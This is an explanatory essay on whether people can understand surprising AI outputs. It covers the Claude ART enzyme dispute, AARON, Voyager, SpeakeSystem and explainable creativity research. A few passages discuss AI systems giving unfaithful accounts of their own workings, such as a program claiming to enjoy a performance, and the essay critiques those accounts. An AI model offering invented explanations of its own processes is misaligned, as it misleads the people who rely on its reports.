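# Can people understand AI systems that seem to have ideas of their own?

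## What it means for an AI to have ideas of its own, and for a person to understand them

AI systems sometimes produce work that surprises the people who use them. A painting program draws something its programmer did not plan, a Go program plays a move that professionals would have rejected, or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text) writes a proof that mathematicians struggle to follow. Programs of this sort go back to the 1970s, and artists, game players, physicists and mathematicians have all tried to work out what their machines were doing and what they themselves could learn from it. How far they got depends on the kind of system and on what "understanding" means, because the word covers several achievements, and a person can manage one without the others.

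### The enzyme dispute

A dispute among biologists in autumn 2026 shows why the phrase "an idea of its own" needs care. On 23 September the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that its language model, Claude, had found an unusual genetic system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company said Claude made the discovery "autonomously", with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system has three parts: a reverse transcriptase, which is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA; a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function; and an array, which is a long row of repeated stretches of DNA. The find caused excitement because biologists first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind much of today's gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeats. In the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents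 discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the new family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work, as The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says he identified the sequences in 2022, and his group called them "jumbotrons" but had published nothing about them.

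If Claude had an idea of its own here, it was to treat the repeats as interesting, since the scientists had asked for one of the other two parts of ART and biologists already knew about the other. Anthropic's biologists told about 950 agents, copies of Claude that can plan and carry out tasks, to search a database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The instructions directed the agents towards undescribed partner genes beside the enzyme and did not mention repeats, according to *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The enzyme was already known because a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described it in a giant virus named MarsHill, along with a non-coding region next to it, as Diario TI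 notes in *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*.

Training data, the text a model learns from, are much harder to check from outside. The 2021 paper was public, and Claude may well have learned from it. The dispute is over Mestre's unpublished work. He told elDiarioAR that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. But access through one customer's account would not by itself bring those files into an experiment at Anthropic. They would also have had to enter the training data or reach the company's scientists some other way. Anthropic has said that it did not train the model on user transcripts. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work, and Mestre himself says he cannot prove that it did.

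He thinks a different explanation is more plausible. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that the search had "considerably more prior scientific knowledge and human direction" behind it than the announcement suggested. He also objected that the biological problem was narrow and that experts had computed the dataset beforehand, as Sabah reported in *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). The second complaint seems a fair objection to the word "autonomous". It does less damage to the narrower claim about the repeats, unless the scientists already knew that the repeats were there, which Mestre suspects but has not proved.

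People select among the results afterwards, which is easy to overlook. In 21 hours the search picked out about 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent filed a report on ART, people tested it in the laboratory, and the company then chose which result to announce. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that agents "can pursue a very large number of unproductive paths rapidly". One striking find from that many paths is weaker evidence of the system's good judgement than the same find from a single attempt. Finkelstein also pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, who would recognise a promising candidate.

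An *apparent idea of its own* is an output that advances the work and that no human collaborator requested or foresaw. The word "apparent" signals that the definition does not assume that the system has a mind or that the idea is original. For example, if Mestre's files had leaked into the training data, the idea would really be Mestre's, but the repeats would still count as an apparent idea of Claude's because nobody running the search had asked for them. If Anthropic's scientists had known about the repeats and steered the agents to them, the repeats would not count as an apparent idea.

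### Whether a machine can be creative

Philosophers had been arguing about machine creativity for decades before this. The best-known account of creativity comes from Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable, and said it could be new to whoever has it or new in history. If Mestre's dates are right, ART was not new in history, but an agent could still have come up with it independently.

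Boden also sorted creativity by how the ideas come about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity stays within an accepted set of rules, such as a style of painting, and finds possibilities nobody had tried. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which allows ideas that the old rules excluded, as when composers gave up the home key. The search for ART looks mostly exploratory. Finkelstein made nearly the same distinction in telling CNN that AI is good at the "needle in a haystack search" and not at the "imaginative breakthrough". Boden thought computers could plainly *appear* creative, but she considered whether they could really be creative a philosophical question that no list of achievements would answer.

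Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist who writes about art, doubts that the vocabulary fits computers. *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) argues that art is something social agents make for one another. A program has no part in those relationships, so it is a tool, like a camera, and the artist is whoever made or used it. On this argument, surprise proves little, since photographers also get pictures they did not plan and nobody credits the film. The argument carries over to biology only in part, because it bears on the social question of who deserves credit for ART but not on whether the array exists.

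Anthropic's biologists need to know why the AI flagged that piece of DNA, whether it was a tool they used to make a discovery, as Hertzmann would say, or a colleague.

### What there is to understand

A collaborator can understand the *product*, which means being able to say why an output works and to reuse what makes it work in a new problem. This takes more than knowing that the output is correct. For instance, a computer can check every step of a formal proof written in a language such as Lean, and a reader can trust the result without knowing why the theorem is true. With ART, understanding of the product has hardly begun. Earlier measurements cited by SMARTmania suggest that the array is heavily copied into RNA: fifteen minutes after infection, its short RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the RNA copied from one virus's DNA. But Anthropic's team has not shown that the enzyme is active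 or what the system does for the virus. The two sides agree that they found the same thing, but they agree less about what it is. Mestre told elDiarioAR that the molecules are retrons, a known class of reverse transcriptase system, and that they do not resemble CRISPR at all.

Understanding the *process* means knowing what happened inside the system to produce the output. An explanation that matches this process is *faithful*. Many explanations sound right but aren't faithful, including some that systems give for their own outputs, because a good reason for an output may have played no part in producing it.

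A person can also understand the system's habits. A regular user builds up a *working model*, a picture of the system that she uses to predict and steer it. Psychologists call this a mental model. It can be crude, or wrong about how the system works inside, and still help her do both.

Claims to understand are cheap, so it helps to have tests:

- Prediction: can the person say in advance what the system will do with a new input?
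- Explanation: can she say why a particular output works?
- Reuse: can she apply the principle to a new problem without the system's help? (Philosophers of science have a related criterion for understanding a theory.)
- Steering: can she get the system to do something different, or correct it when it goes wrong?

A person can pass one test of understanding an AI's idea and fail another. For example, suppose a courier firm uses software to put each morning's deliveries in order. Ana, a driver, notices that the software sends her past the hospital in mid-morning and back to it at the end of the day. It looks like a mistake, yet she gets home earlier. After a month she can predict where the hospital will fall on almost any list, and she has found that typing in a deadline moves it up, but she doesn't know why the order works. Ben, who plans routes at head office and has never used the software,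 sees the reason on a map. The hospital's only exit leads onto the ring road, which is inconvenient halfway through a round but the quickest way home at the end. He uses the same principle to plan deliveries by hand in another town, but he can only guess how the software will order tomorrow's list.

Ana meets the tests for prediction and steering, and Ben meets those for explanation and reuse. Neither knows how the software produced the order. Ben is right that the order saves time because of the ring road, but the software may have arrived at it without taking the ring road into account.

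### Three kinds of system, opaque for different reasons

The courier firm's software could work in at least three ways, and Ana would see the same list every morning.

A program that plans deliveries might follow written rules. For example, a programmer might have told it years ago to put hospitals last, because one early customer took parcels only in the afternoon. Anyone who can read the code can find that line. But a program with thousands of such rules can still be *opaque*, meaning that a given person cannot follow its workings, even if they can inspect every part. This is because each rule can change the conditions under which the next applies, and after enough steps the programmer can no longer foresee the result of rules she wrote herself.

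Or the software might run a search, also called an optimisation procedure. The programmer specifies what counts as good, here a short total driving time, and how to generate candidates. The program then tries enormous numbers of orders and keeps the best it finds. The code may fit on a page, and an engineer could log every candidate. The log would show that putting the hospital last took 212 minutes and putting it fourth took 231, but a person would still have to work out, as Ben did, that the ring road was the reason.

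The third possibility is a trained neural network. A network does a long chain of simple arithmetic. It turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It shows the network examples, here thousands of rounds that earlier drivers planned, and adjusts the weights slightly after each one to bring the network's answers closer to the drivers'. Those drivers may have left the hospital until last because of its exit, or because they liked the canteen. The engineers can print every weight, of which a large model has billions, but the weights have no labels. One piece of knowledge may be spread over many weights, each of which may also serve other purposes.

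The difference matters when something changes. If the hospital opens a second exit, the rule-following program will still put the hospital last, but the search program may not if it is given a new map. It is hard to predict what the network will do without testing it. Many real systems combine these approaches. Anthropic's biologists, for example, ran hundreds of copies of a neural network inside a framework of ordinary code, and together the copies amounted to a search.

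### Looking inside a network

*Interpretability* is research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from what happens inside it. Researchers study the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Activations change with every input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed once training ends.

Suppose researchers suspect that the courier network has learned about awkward exits. They might record its activations on many addresses with such an exit and many without, then take the difference between the two averages. The result is a *concept vector*, a direction in the activations that stands for one piece of knowledge. So far they have only a correlation, because the network could carry information about exits without using it to order the stops. To test whether it uses the information, the researchers need an *intervention*, a deliberate change to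 an activation. For example, they could subtract the vector while the network plans a round and see where it places the hospital. If the hospital moves to mid-morning, they have evidence that the network's knowledge of exits helped cause the original order. If it stays last, the canteen is again a plausible explanation.

The ART work includes both this inward-looking evidence and the more ordinary kind. SMARTmania retells the sequence of events from the agents' logs. A supervising agent sent another to examine the DNA just in front of the genes for an unusual group of enzymes. The second agent read the DNA as plain text, in the letters A, C, G and T, and remarked on an array of repeats that might be like CRISPR. It counted the repeats, measured their spacing and compared them with known systems only afterwards. Yoon and colleagues attribute the recognition to specific internal signals in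 Mythos 5, the version of Claude they used, that respond to repeated DNA.

This claim about process is believable, but it comes from the company's own report, which has not been peer reviewed. Such signals could explain how an agent picked out the array once it was reading the DNA letters. They would presumably respond to repeats whether or not the model had ever encountered Mestre's jumbotrons, so they do little to settle his complaint. They also don't explain why the supervising agent chose to look at that stretch of DNA.

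## AARON, the painting program its author could not fully explain

Harold Cohen (1928–2016) was already a successful British painter when he took up programming. He represented the United Kingdom at the Venice Biennale in 1966, and two years later he moved to the University of California, San Diego, where a music student offered within days to teach him to program. The offer suited him because, as he recalled in *Driving the Creative Machine*, a 2010 talk at the Orcas Center, he already suspected that a painter could devise a set of rules and follow them "almost without thinking" instead of making decisions minute by minute. From around 1973 until his death, he worked on a single program, AARON.

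Cohen wrote AARON's code by hand. The program had no neural network and learned nothing from examples. Cohen could read every line of it but still could not fully explain it, so being able to read a program's code is not enough to understand it completely.

### How AARON drew a line

Early versions of AARON drew abstract shapes, and the first problem was getting a line to close. In his 1988 paper *How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden*, Cohen compared the program's method to driving a loop around a parking lot. The driver imagines a few intermediate destinations, veers towards each in turn and ends up back where she started. Another rule was that shapes could not overlap. When an unfinished line was about to run into an earlier shape, the program had to change the line's route, and the detours produced richer and less predictable shapes than the closing rule alone would have.

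In 1980 Cohen adapted a method from small children, who scribble round and round until a line strays outside the scribble and encloses it. AARON first built a core, which stayed hidden in the finished picture, and then drew an outline around it. A colleague asked whether it could draw an animal. Cohen knew little about what animals look like, so he used a simple stick figure as the core, and the outlines came out startlingly like the rock drawings of the African Bushmen. When he changed only the core, thickening it to allow for the bulk of the body, the drawings looked more like the cave art of northern Europe.

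By 1988 AARON was drawing people in gardens. One of its rules determines how carefully to draw each part of the body, and we can trace that rule through to the finished drawing. To draw a standing figure who points with her right hand, for example, the program uses stored information about which parts a body has, their usual sizes, where the joints are, how far each joint bends and how a person keeps her balance. From this it builds a stick figure in the right pose and adds lines to give it bulk. It then copies the result onto a grid and marks the cells that the body fills.

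The program then draws the outline by setting target points around the marked cells and moving the pen from one towards the next. It checks the pen's position and corrects the course as it goes, never planning a whole line in advance. The targets are closer to the body and to each other around the hand than around the thigh, and the program checks more often there. As a result, the line around the fingers is tight and full of small turns, while the line down the thigh is loose, much as it would be in a sketch by someone who cared more about hands.

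Cohen could trace a mark like that back to its cause, and he could do the same with many mistakes. In AARON's first pictures of groups, people often stood on each other's feet because the program found space for each figure on the flat page without working out where the figure would be standing on the ground. Cohen fixed this by adding a floor plan.

Cohen had less success explaining the drawings' overall manner. Viewers often attributed a personality to AARON, and in 1979 he wrote, "I know of nothing in the program to account for it." His son Paul Cohen, a computer scientist, quotes the remark in an essay for the digital-art magazine Right Click Save, along with his father's admission that he would not have known how to give the program a different personality. By 1988 Cohen had concluded that AARON's style emerged from so many interacting processes that it was meaningless to ask how much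 any one of them contributed. That seems too strong, given how a thicker stick figure had changed the animals. But he discovered that effect by running the program, and he could hardly have predicted it from the code.

### The problem of colour

For its first decade or so AARON only drew, and Cohen coloured some of the drawings himself. He came to find this absurd. "Was it working for me or was I working for it?" he asked in the Orcas Center talk. He was an expert colourist, but he couldn't see how to turn his expertise into code.

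Cohen eventually decided that he had been wrong to assume a program must colour the way a person does. Human painters see colour very well but can't hold a complicated colour scheme in their heads, so they put down a colour, look at it and adjust. AARON had no camera, so it couldn't do this, but it could store a complete scheme exactly. Cohen stopped trying to imitate painters and wrote rules for planning the colours instead.

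Cohen's dates for this insight are unreliable. In the talk he said that it came to him in the mid-1980s, after an IBM computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. That match took place in 1997, and AARON was already colouring pictures by then. The Computer History Museum's *Into the Archives* (2017) describes an exhibition in the spring of 1995 at which a robot controlled by AARON made a new colour painting each day. In *Mind, Machine, and Creativity* (2013), the psychologist Louise Sundararajan, who corresponded with Cohen about his work, dates the insight to around 1985. Cohen must have added the chess story later. The slip is small, but it matters because most of what is known about AARON's colouring comes from his own recollections.

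The colouring rules were a long list of situations that might arise as a picture developed, each with an instruction for what to do. Situations involving colour are hard to define, especially while the rest of the picture is still changing, so the list kept growing. A change in one place often broke something elsewhere. This is how programs of written rules usually become opaque, and Cohen got stuck.

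In 2006 he started to rewrite the list. The old rules specified each colour as an amount of red, green and blue, as most software does. The new ones would use hue (whether a colour is green or orange, say), lightness, and saturation, which is how far the colour is from grey. Before he had finished, he woke one morning with a different plan in his head, so simple that he took it for the remains of a silly dream. He tried it anyway. Half an hour later AARON was producing images that he judged as good as anything the rules had made, and a good deal more varied. (Franz's *Exploring the Code of Creativity*, a profile from the company that sells the version of the Lisp programming language he used, says that the code took him twenty minutes, after breakfast.)

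### The short program, step by step

Cohen (2009), in *The Art of Self-Assembly*, described how the replacement worked:

1. For each image, the program picks nine numbers at random: three from a high range, three from a middle range and three from a low range. Lightness and saturation can take only these nine values in that image. (The original version had seven numbers in each range.)
2. It writes a "script", which is a list of two-letter codes. The first letter gives the range for lightness and the second the range for saturation. HL, for example, means high lightness and low saturation, a pale greyish colour. There are nine possible codes.
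3. It gives each code in the script a percentage, which sets how often to use it.
4. Whenever the picture needs a new colour, the program picks a code according to those percentages, then takes one of the three numbers in each range that the code names.

AARON chose hues separately. In the earliest versions, all the leaves on a tree had the same hue and differed only in lightness and saturation. Later versions related the hues to the background and to one another.

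One of Cohen's sample scripts was HM 70 per cent, ML 20 per cent and HH 10 per cent. To illustrate with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 100, let the high range be 72, 80 and 88, the middle 42, 50 and 58, and the low 12, 20 and 28. Suppose a tree's hue is green. For the first leaf the program picks HM, then a lightness of 80 and a saturation of 42, which gives a light and fairly soft green. Most of the other leaves are similar. About one in five gets ML and is darker and greyer, and about one in ten gets HH and is both light and vivid. The program never checks whether the result looks good.

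At first, the codes and percentages were random too. Cohen wondered why anyone would expect this to produce a usable colour scheme except by accident, yet most of the schemes were usable. One script produced delicate, silvery greys unlike anything the old rules had made or he would have painted himself. Another produced an almost completely black picture. The greys are a good example of what looks like AARON's own idea, since nobody had asked for them or foreseen them. Cohen came up with the algorithm that produced them, though he said it felt almost as if the program had told him to leave the method to it.

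### What he understood and what he didn't

In the Orcas Center talk, Cohen called the form of AARON's new expertise "quite alien to me". He could not see why it worked as well as it did, and for years afterwards he had to reread his own code before he could describe it. The rereading doesn't prove much, because programmers often forget their code, but his other difficulties are more interesting.

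He knew the process about as well as anyone could. He could have had AARON record, for every leaf, which code it picked and which numbers it drew. But he did not understand the product, because he could not say why colours chosen this way went well together. Ben, the route planner in the courier example, had the opposite problem.

Of the four tests, Cohen did badly on prediction. He wrote in 2009 that in three years of using the algorithm, he had never been able to read a script and foresee the result, as a musician might hear a melody by reading the score. Some of this was due to chance. He told Sundararajan that nobody can know what a program will produce without running it unless it is fully deterministic. That is true of a single picture, as it is of a single roll of a die, but someone who understands dice can predict roughly how a thousand rolls will turn out. Cohen's scripts also had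 stable tendencies, since he kept a handful that "consistently" gave vivid results, but he could predict how a script would behave only after watching it run.

Harold Cohen could not explain why AARON's colouring algorithm worked so well, although he seems to have thought at one point that he could. The abstract of a talk he gave in November 2006, preserved in the Computer Arts Society's *Harold Cohen AARON, Colorist* (2012), promises to describe "how and why it works as well as it does". But by 2009 he was arguing that the algorithm must somehow contain his knowledge of colour, because its success would otherwise be a very unlikely accident. He admitted that he had no idea how half a lifetime of that knowledge had ended up in a few lines of code. Even if he was right, that would explain where the algorithm came from but not why its colours look good.

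He also could not use the method himself with a brush. He did apply a broader lesson about programming, though no principle of colour, to another problem, which was how AARON might invent its own shapes. Until then he had written separate code for each family of leaves or flowers. In 2009 he wrote rules for how small triangular cells should attach to one another, and let the program trace an outline around whatever grew.

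Cohen understood the shapes better than the colours. If each new cell had to attach to the latest one, the result was a meandering tendril. If the program sometimes went back to an earlier cell, the shape branched like a plant, and wider cells turned the plant into a cactus. He could see why each change had its effect. But he told his Orcas Center audience that when he started from something he wanted, such as an octopus or a fish, and tried to work out the rules for it, the results were "uniformly hopeless".

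Cohen could steer AARON's colours only roughly. He had never managed to invent a script for an effect he wanted, and he could modify an existing one only "in the most general way". Instead, he ran many scripts and kept the ones he liked, much as plant breeders improved their crops for centuries without knowing about genetics. This gave him pictures he was happy to show, and enough of them to fill galleries.

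### Whether he only needed the mathematics

A sceptic might say that AARON was not mysterious. The algorithm was tiny, and a statistician could have analysed it in an afternoon. On this view, Cohen, a painter, could not fully explain the program because he had not analysed it mathematically.

Under the sample script, 80 per cent of colours take their lightness from the high range and 20 per cent from the middle one. With the invented numbers, where the three ranges average 80, 50 and 20, the average lightness is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74. The average saturation is 0.7 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 47. A reader can therefore predict, before running the program, that the colours will be mostly light and moderately saturated, with some greyer patches and a few vivid ones. Someone who regularly made such calculations might well get better at reading scripts than Cohen was.

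The sums also suggest a reason for the algorithm's success. Nine values make a restricted palette, which may help unify a picture, and the uneven percentages give it a dominant tone with a few accents. A researcher could easily test this by letting the values vary freely, or by giving every code the same share, and asking people whether the pictures got worse. Cohen reports no such experiment in his accounts of 2009 and 2010.

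But a picture with averages of 74 and 47 can be beautiful or dull. How a colour looks depends on what is next to it, how much of it there is and who is looking. In 2006, when Cohen considered whether AARON could learn to judge its own pictures, he noted that he could record the values of its variables, but that they were not "a useful description of the images" (quoted in Right Click Save). An explanation of why the algorithm works would have to include how viewers respond to colour, which the code does not describe.

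Paul Cohen is more hopeful than his father, Harold, was about finding the causes of a program's unexpected behaviour. He thinks programs can now write and test other programs so quickly that people could probably find those causes without much effort. They would still need a person, or some substitute for one, to judge which pictures were good. Harold Cohen could have understood more of his algorithm than he did, but he would have needed more than mathematics to do so.

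### From assistant to collaborator

People asked Cohen all his life whether AARON was creative, and his answer changed. In 1976 he wrote that its drawings were probably as good and as original as any he had made himself, but that it only played "the legal moves in the current game". Unlike artists, AARON did not keep developing its picture of the world. For a long time Cohen avoided the word "creative" whenever he could.

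In 2001 Cohen proposed a test to Wired magazine in which AARON would have to make a drawing in August that it could not have made in January. Cohen kept rewriting AARON, so it could pass easily if his changes counted. The test is demanding only if the program has to change without his help, which AARON never did. He made the same point in a February 2005 email, writing that he could change the rules and AARON could not, because it "IS the rules". He said this made AARON the most remarkable artist's assistant in history, but not an artist.

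The colour algorithm came the following year and made this position harder to hold. Sundararajan describes Cohen as consistently rejecting claims that machines are creative, but in 2009 Cohen wrote, "I'll allow that AARON is creative, with respect to both color and form". He attached little importance to this concession and cared more about his relationship with the program. A year later he said that it was wrong to divide the credit between himself and AARON, and that the creativity lay in "the dialog between program and programmer".

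The exchange between Cohen and AARON was only loosely a dialogue. AARON produced pictures, and Cohen changed the code in response, slightly on most days and drastically every few years. He told Sundararajan that he looked in particular at the outliers, results he had not anticipated, for clues about where to go next. So the program influenced him, and through him its own later versions. But AARON carried no experience from one drawing to the next, as the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan pointed out in 2000, and only Cohen remembered earlier attempts.

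Once AARON could invent shapes as well as colour them, it could produce whole pictures with no input from Harold Cohen. He had worked towards this for decades, but he missed the exchange with the program and called the result his biggest personal crisis in many years. In 2010 he took some small printed panels left over from a failed bid for a public commission and painted over their grey backgrounds in oils, "for want of anything better to do". The improvement astonished him, and within months he was painting over all of AARON's images. He now described himself as a collaborator who had given up his exclusive role as rule-giver. In 2011 he said that he no longer thought much about the program's autonomy.

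When Cohen made the painted backgrounds, he could not explain them either. He told the Orcas Center audience that he worked out only well afterwards that AARON's prints had become simpler and flatter, which made it harder for viewers to believe anyone had meant anything by them, and that visible brushwork helped. The backgrounds were Cohen's own idea and he painted them himself, but he still had to look at the result before he could say why it worked.

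## Voyager and SpeakeSystem, machines that improvise with musicians

A musician who improvises with a computer has a second or two to guess what the machine is doing and play something back, whereas Cohen could look at one of AARON's pictures for as long as he liked before deciding what to do next. George Lewis, an American composer and trombonist, began work on an improvising partner called Voyager in the mid-1980s, and he and his engineers still update it. Like AARON, it started as a program of handwritten rules and random numbers. Most of the people who play with it have never read those rules, so they have learned what they know about it on stage.

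### How Voyager listens and what it plays

Lewis described the program in *Too Many Notes* (2000), and Miller's *All of the Rules of Jazz* (2020) explains its design in detail. Voyager receives the player's sound as a stream of notes, each with a pitch and a loudness. It keeps averages rather than looking for keys, chords or tunes. In his notes to *Voyager* (1993), a recording with the saxophonist Roscoe Mitchell, Lewis lists some of what the program measures: volume, register, note length, how far apart the notes are in pitch, and how often the player is silent.

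Suppose the program averages volume over the last ten notes, and a trombonist who has been playing at a volume of 90 drops to 30. The average is still 84 after one soft note, but falls to 60 after five. One odd note therefore has little effect on the average, which soon shifts if the player keeps up the change.

The version in the 2000 essay has 64 voices, each of which plays one note at a time. The program groups them into "ensembles", and every few seconds a routine sets the number of voices in the next ensemble and determines whether the existing ones are broken up. Each new ensemble gets its own instrumental sounds, set of pitches, tempo and method of making melodies. Another setting makes it imitate the human player, do the opposite or ignore the player. Several ensembles can play at once, so one might copy the spacing of the trombonist's pitches but not his rhythm while another repeats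 what he has just played much more quietly.

In the 1993 version, random numbers determined the melody, harmony and rhythm, as well as whether and how the program reacted to its input. If nobody else played, it generated everything at random, so it could start a piece or continue one alone.

All this makes it hard to explain why Voyager plays what it does at a particular moment. Suppose a pianist is playing soft high chords and Voyager bursts in with loud low bells. The ensemble may be set to oppose her or ignore her, or it may be imitating something else about her playing, such as how often she pauses. Miller knows the design well but considers it impossible to tell from a performance which of the program's decisions led to a given passage. He can recognise broader habits, though. In a 2016 concert with the pianist Jason Moran at the Kennedy Center in Washington, he hears the program pause,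 bring in new material and follow Moran's sudden changes of loudness.

### What players come to know about it

Lewis writes in his notes to the 1993 recording that the performer cannot control Voyager because it is not an instrument. She can influence it, though, and he advises her to work out how the music she wants to hear is organised and then start playing that way herself. Miller reports that he elsewhere calls this "getting the system's attention". The method can work because of the averages, but it often fails because of the settings for opposing and ignoring the performer.

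A player can learn this much by ear. Zane East, who reviewed the recording for the *Computer Music Journal*, thought a performer doesn't need to be an expert on how the program works, so long as both sides play and listen. But East also heard Voyager as mainly reacting to the humans, when it does a good deal on its own. Listeners are easily fooled, because two players who happen to get louder at the same moment sound as if one had answered the other. Sound American's *Stretching The Boundaries* uses Voyager to argue that the way people detect interaction by ear deserves closer scrutiny. Concert reports can't show how much players really hear, but one could find out by secretly cutting off the program's input for half of the pieces and asking the players which half it was.

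Lewis gives Voyager the benefit of the doubt when it clashes with the other musicians. In *And the Computer Plays Along*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, he says he may think the program isn't hearing what is going on when in fact it was listening "and maybe it was me". This is good manners among musicians and probably makes for better playing, but someone who explains every clash this way will never discover a fault in the machine.

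But Lewis told the magazine that Voyager "is not good at recognizing simple gestures", and the measurements he lists suggest why. A tune played backwards has the same notes, loudness and gaps between pitches, so its averages are the same too. *Voyaging Towards Forager* (Lewis, 2023) describes his remedy, which was to add a component trained to recognise a set of musical gestures chosen in advance. *Forager*, the piece he wrote for it, premiered in Manchester in November 2022. Each of the five human performers has a page showing the gestures he trained the system on. They are free to play other things, but they know what it has learned to recognise, which Voyager's earlier partners had to guess.

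How well Voyager works with a musician also depends on what she plays. Tod Machover, a composer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the magazine that the rules came from Lewis's own music, and that the program sounded right with Lewis or people who knew his style, but not always with very different music. The musicologist Paul Steinbeck argues in *Listening to Voyager* that the system reflects its maker's values and experience. So a player who seems to understand Voyager may partly be understanding Lewis.

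### The saxophonist's questions

In 2015 the BBC Radio 3 programme *Jazz Line-Up* commissioned SpeakeSystem for a live performance with the alto saxophonist Martin Speake. The program's input is the sound of an instrument that plays one note at a time, and its output is notes for a synthesizer. After the performance, Speake, an audience member and the program's designer went through the recording and attached comments to moments on a timeline.

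At one point Speake said he had wanted the algorithm to find a new way of interacting with him. At another, the listener wondered what the two players were thinking and added, "The algorithm not a lot I suspect!", because it wasn't playing. The designer said the program had a reset function that occasionally made it forget Speake's patterns. Speake said he had wondered about that, and that the program's responses had sometimes seemed logical but "at other times it didn't make sense to me".

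Llano, d'Inverno and colleagues (2022) use the episode in *Explainable Computational Creativity* to show what improvising machines lack. The designer could explain how the program worked in general but not what it had been doing at a given moment. A human player could have said that he dropped out to give Speake some room, and Speake could have answered that he'd have preferred a challenge. SpeakeSystem could not give or discuss a reason, and Speake could not signal to it during the performance.

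The missing reasons look like the easier problem to fix. SpeakeSystem's source code is public, so anyone who can program could add a log of when each reset happened. Speake could then have checked whether a passage that baffled him came just after a reset. The log would faithfully explain that passage without the program having to hold a conversation. Discussion is harder because the program would have to use what Speake told it.

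### Explainable Computational Creativity

Llano and colleagues work in computational creativity, the field that builds programs to do creative work. At the field's 2020 conference, they first proposed systems that explain themselves while the work is going on and that people can respond to. Most research on explainable AI is about explaining finished results. They give four design principles and illustrate them with an imaginary program that helps an advertising executive sell toothpaste.

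The program suggests a picture of someone gambling with teeth instead of money, because teeth and dice are both white, shiny and roughly cube-shaped. The executive objects that the link to toothpaste isn't obvious. To use this objection, the program needs a *mental model*, a representation of the goal, the conventions of advertising and what this executive likes. It records that she dislikes remote connections. A musical system would need a similar model of Speake, which might record that he was bored with being copied. Voyager's averages describe how someone has been playing lately, but not what he wants.

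*Long-term memory* is a store of earlier attempts, how people reacted to them and what helped, which the program can search when it gets stuck. The toothpaste program finds that another executive once used a tagline to make an abstract advert clearer, and suggests adding one here. *Argumentation* requires the program to pick reasons that suit the listener and to judge when to stop. The toothpaste program argues that the picture is a little repulsive and that people remember repulsive adverts. Llano and colleagues set limits on this; for example, a system must not keep pushing an image that its partner has already rejected.

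The last principle, *exposing the creative process*, requires the program to describe its workings and also let people inspect them. The executive looks at a diagram of the program's concepts and sees that dice and teeth are not directly connected. She suggests blending them into one object, which becomes the advert. This is the most interesting step in the example because she gets her idea from a gap in the program's knowledge, which a polished explanation would not have mentioned. But Llano and colleagues wrote both sides of the conversation, so it doesn't show that a real executive would have been patient enough to get that far.

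They tested no system against the four principles and left extending SpeakeSystem to future work. Parts of the scheme do exist. In a 2019 experiment by several of the same researchers, an improvising neural network continuously showed its human partner how confident it was, while sensors on the partner's body sent similar information to the network. The researchers report that this improved both the flow of the collaboration and the quality of the music. This is encouraging, but a musician can't learn from a confidence signal why the network is playing what it plays.

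In *Boosting Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity in Game Design*, Margarido, Machado and colleagues (2025) use their own rating scale to assess ten tools that help people make video games. One, Sentient Sketchbook, suggests alternatives to the map a designer is drawing. It shows scores for her map and for each suggestion, which exposes some of its process. Another tool proposes spaceships and learns from the designer's choices which kinds she prefers, so it has a narrow mental model of her.

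A problem with the proposal itself is that Llano and colleagues don't think explanations of creative work always need to be faithful, although they warn that unfaithful ones can damage trust. They imagine SpeakeSystem telling the listener who asked about the silent passage that it was enjoying Speake's playing and that he was "in the groove". Nothing in their description of the system suggests that it could enjoy anything. The answer might please an audience, but Speake would have learned more from hearing about the reset.

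### Systems that work in ways people can relate to

Simon Colton, one of Llano's co-authors, has since proposed a broader aim in *Experiments in Text-2-Tool-Use for Relatable Computational Creativity*. He calls a system relatable if an ordinary observer could imagine doing what it does. Many image generators aren't relatable because they turn random noise into a picture over many small steps, which is not how people paint.

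His experiments use an app called Art Done Quick, which has tools for decorating pictures with textures, lighting and other effects. Many of the tools have just two sliders. A user asks for a certain look, and the system responds with a series of tool actions that she could have done herself. In offline tests, these series reliably changed images in the requested direction, but the tests don't show whether people learn anything from watching them. The system relies on a trained network that relates pictures to words, so a user could follow every change to her picture without knowing why the network led the system to make it.

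Colton's survey of the field credits Llano and colleagues with design principles and does not name a system built to all four. He is also warier than they were about machines that talk about themselves. Chatbots based on language models are "not reliable witnesses to their own creative processes", he writes, and he calls them "pseudo-relatable" because users may enjoy and even profit from explanations that are fiction. (Researchers can now check some of these explanations against what happens inside the network, as they did when Claude planned a rhyme.)

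### Is it enough to treat the machine as a player with aims?

Asking for any of this may seem unfair, since a bassist doesn't know what is happening in her drummer's brain. When he starts to play more sparsely, she thinks he wants her to take a solo, and she takes one. If he is pleased, she seems to have understood him well enough.

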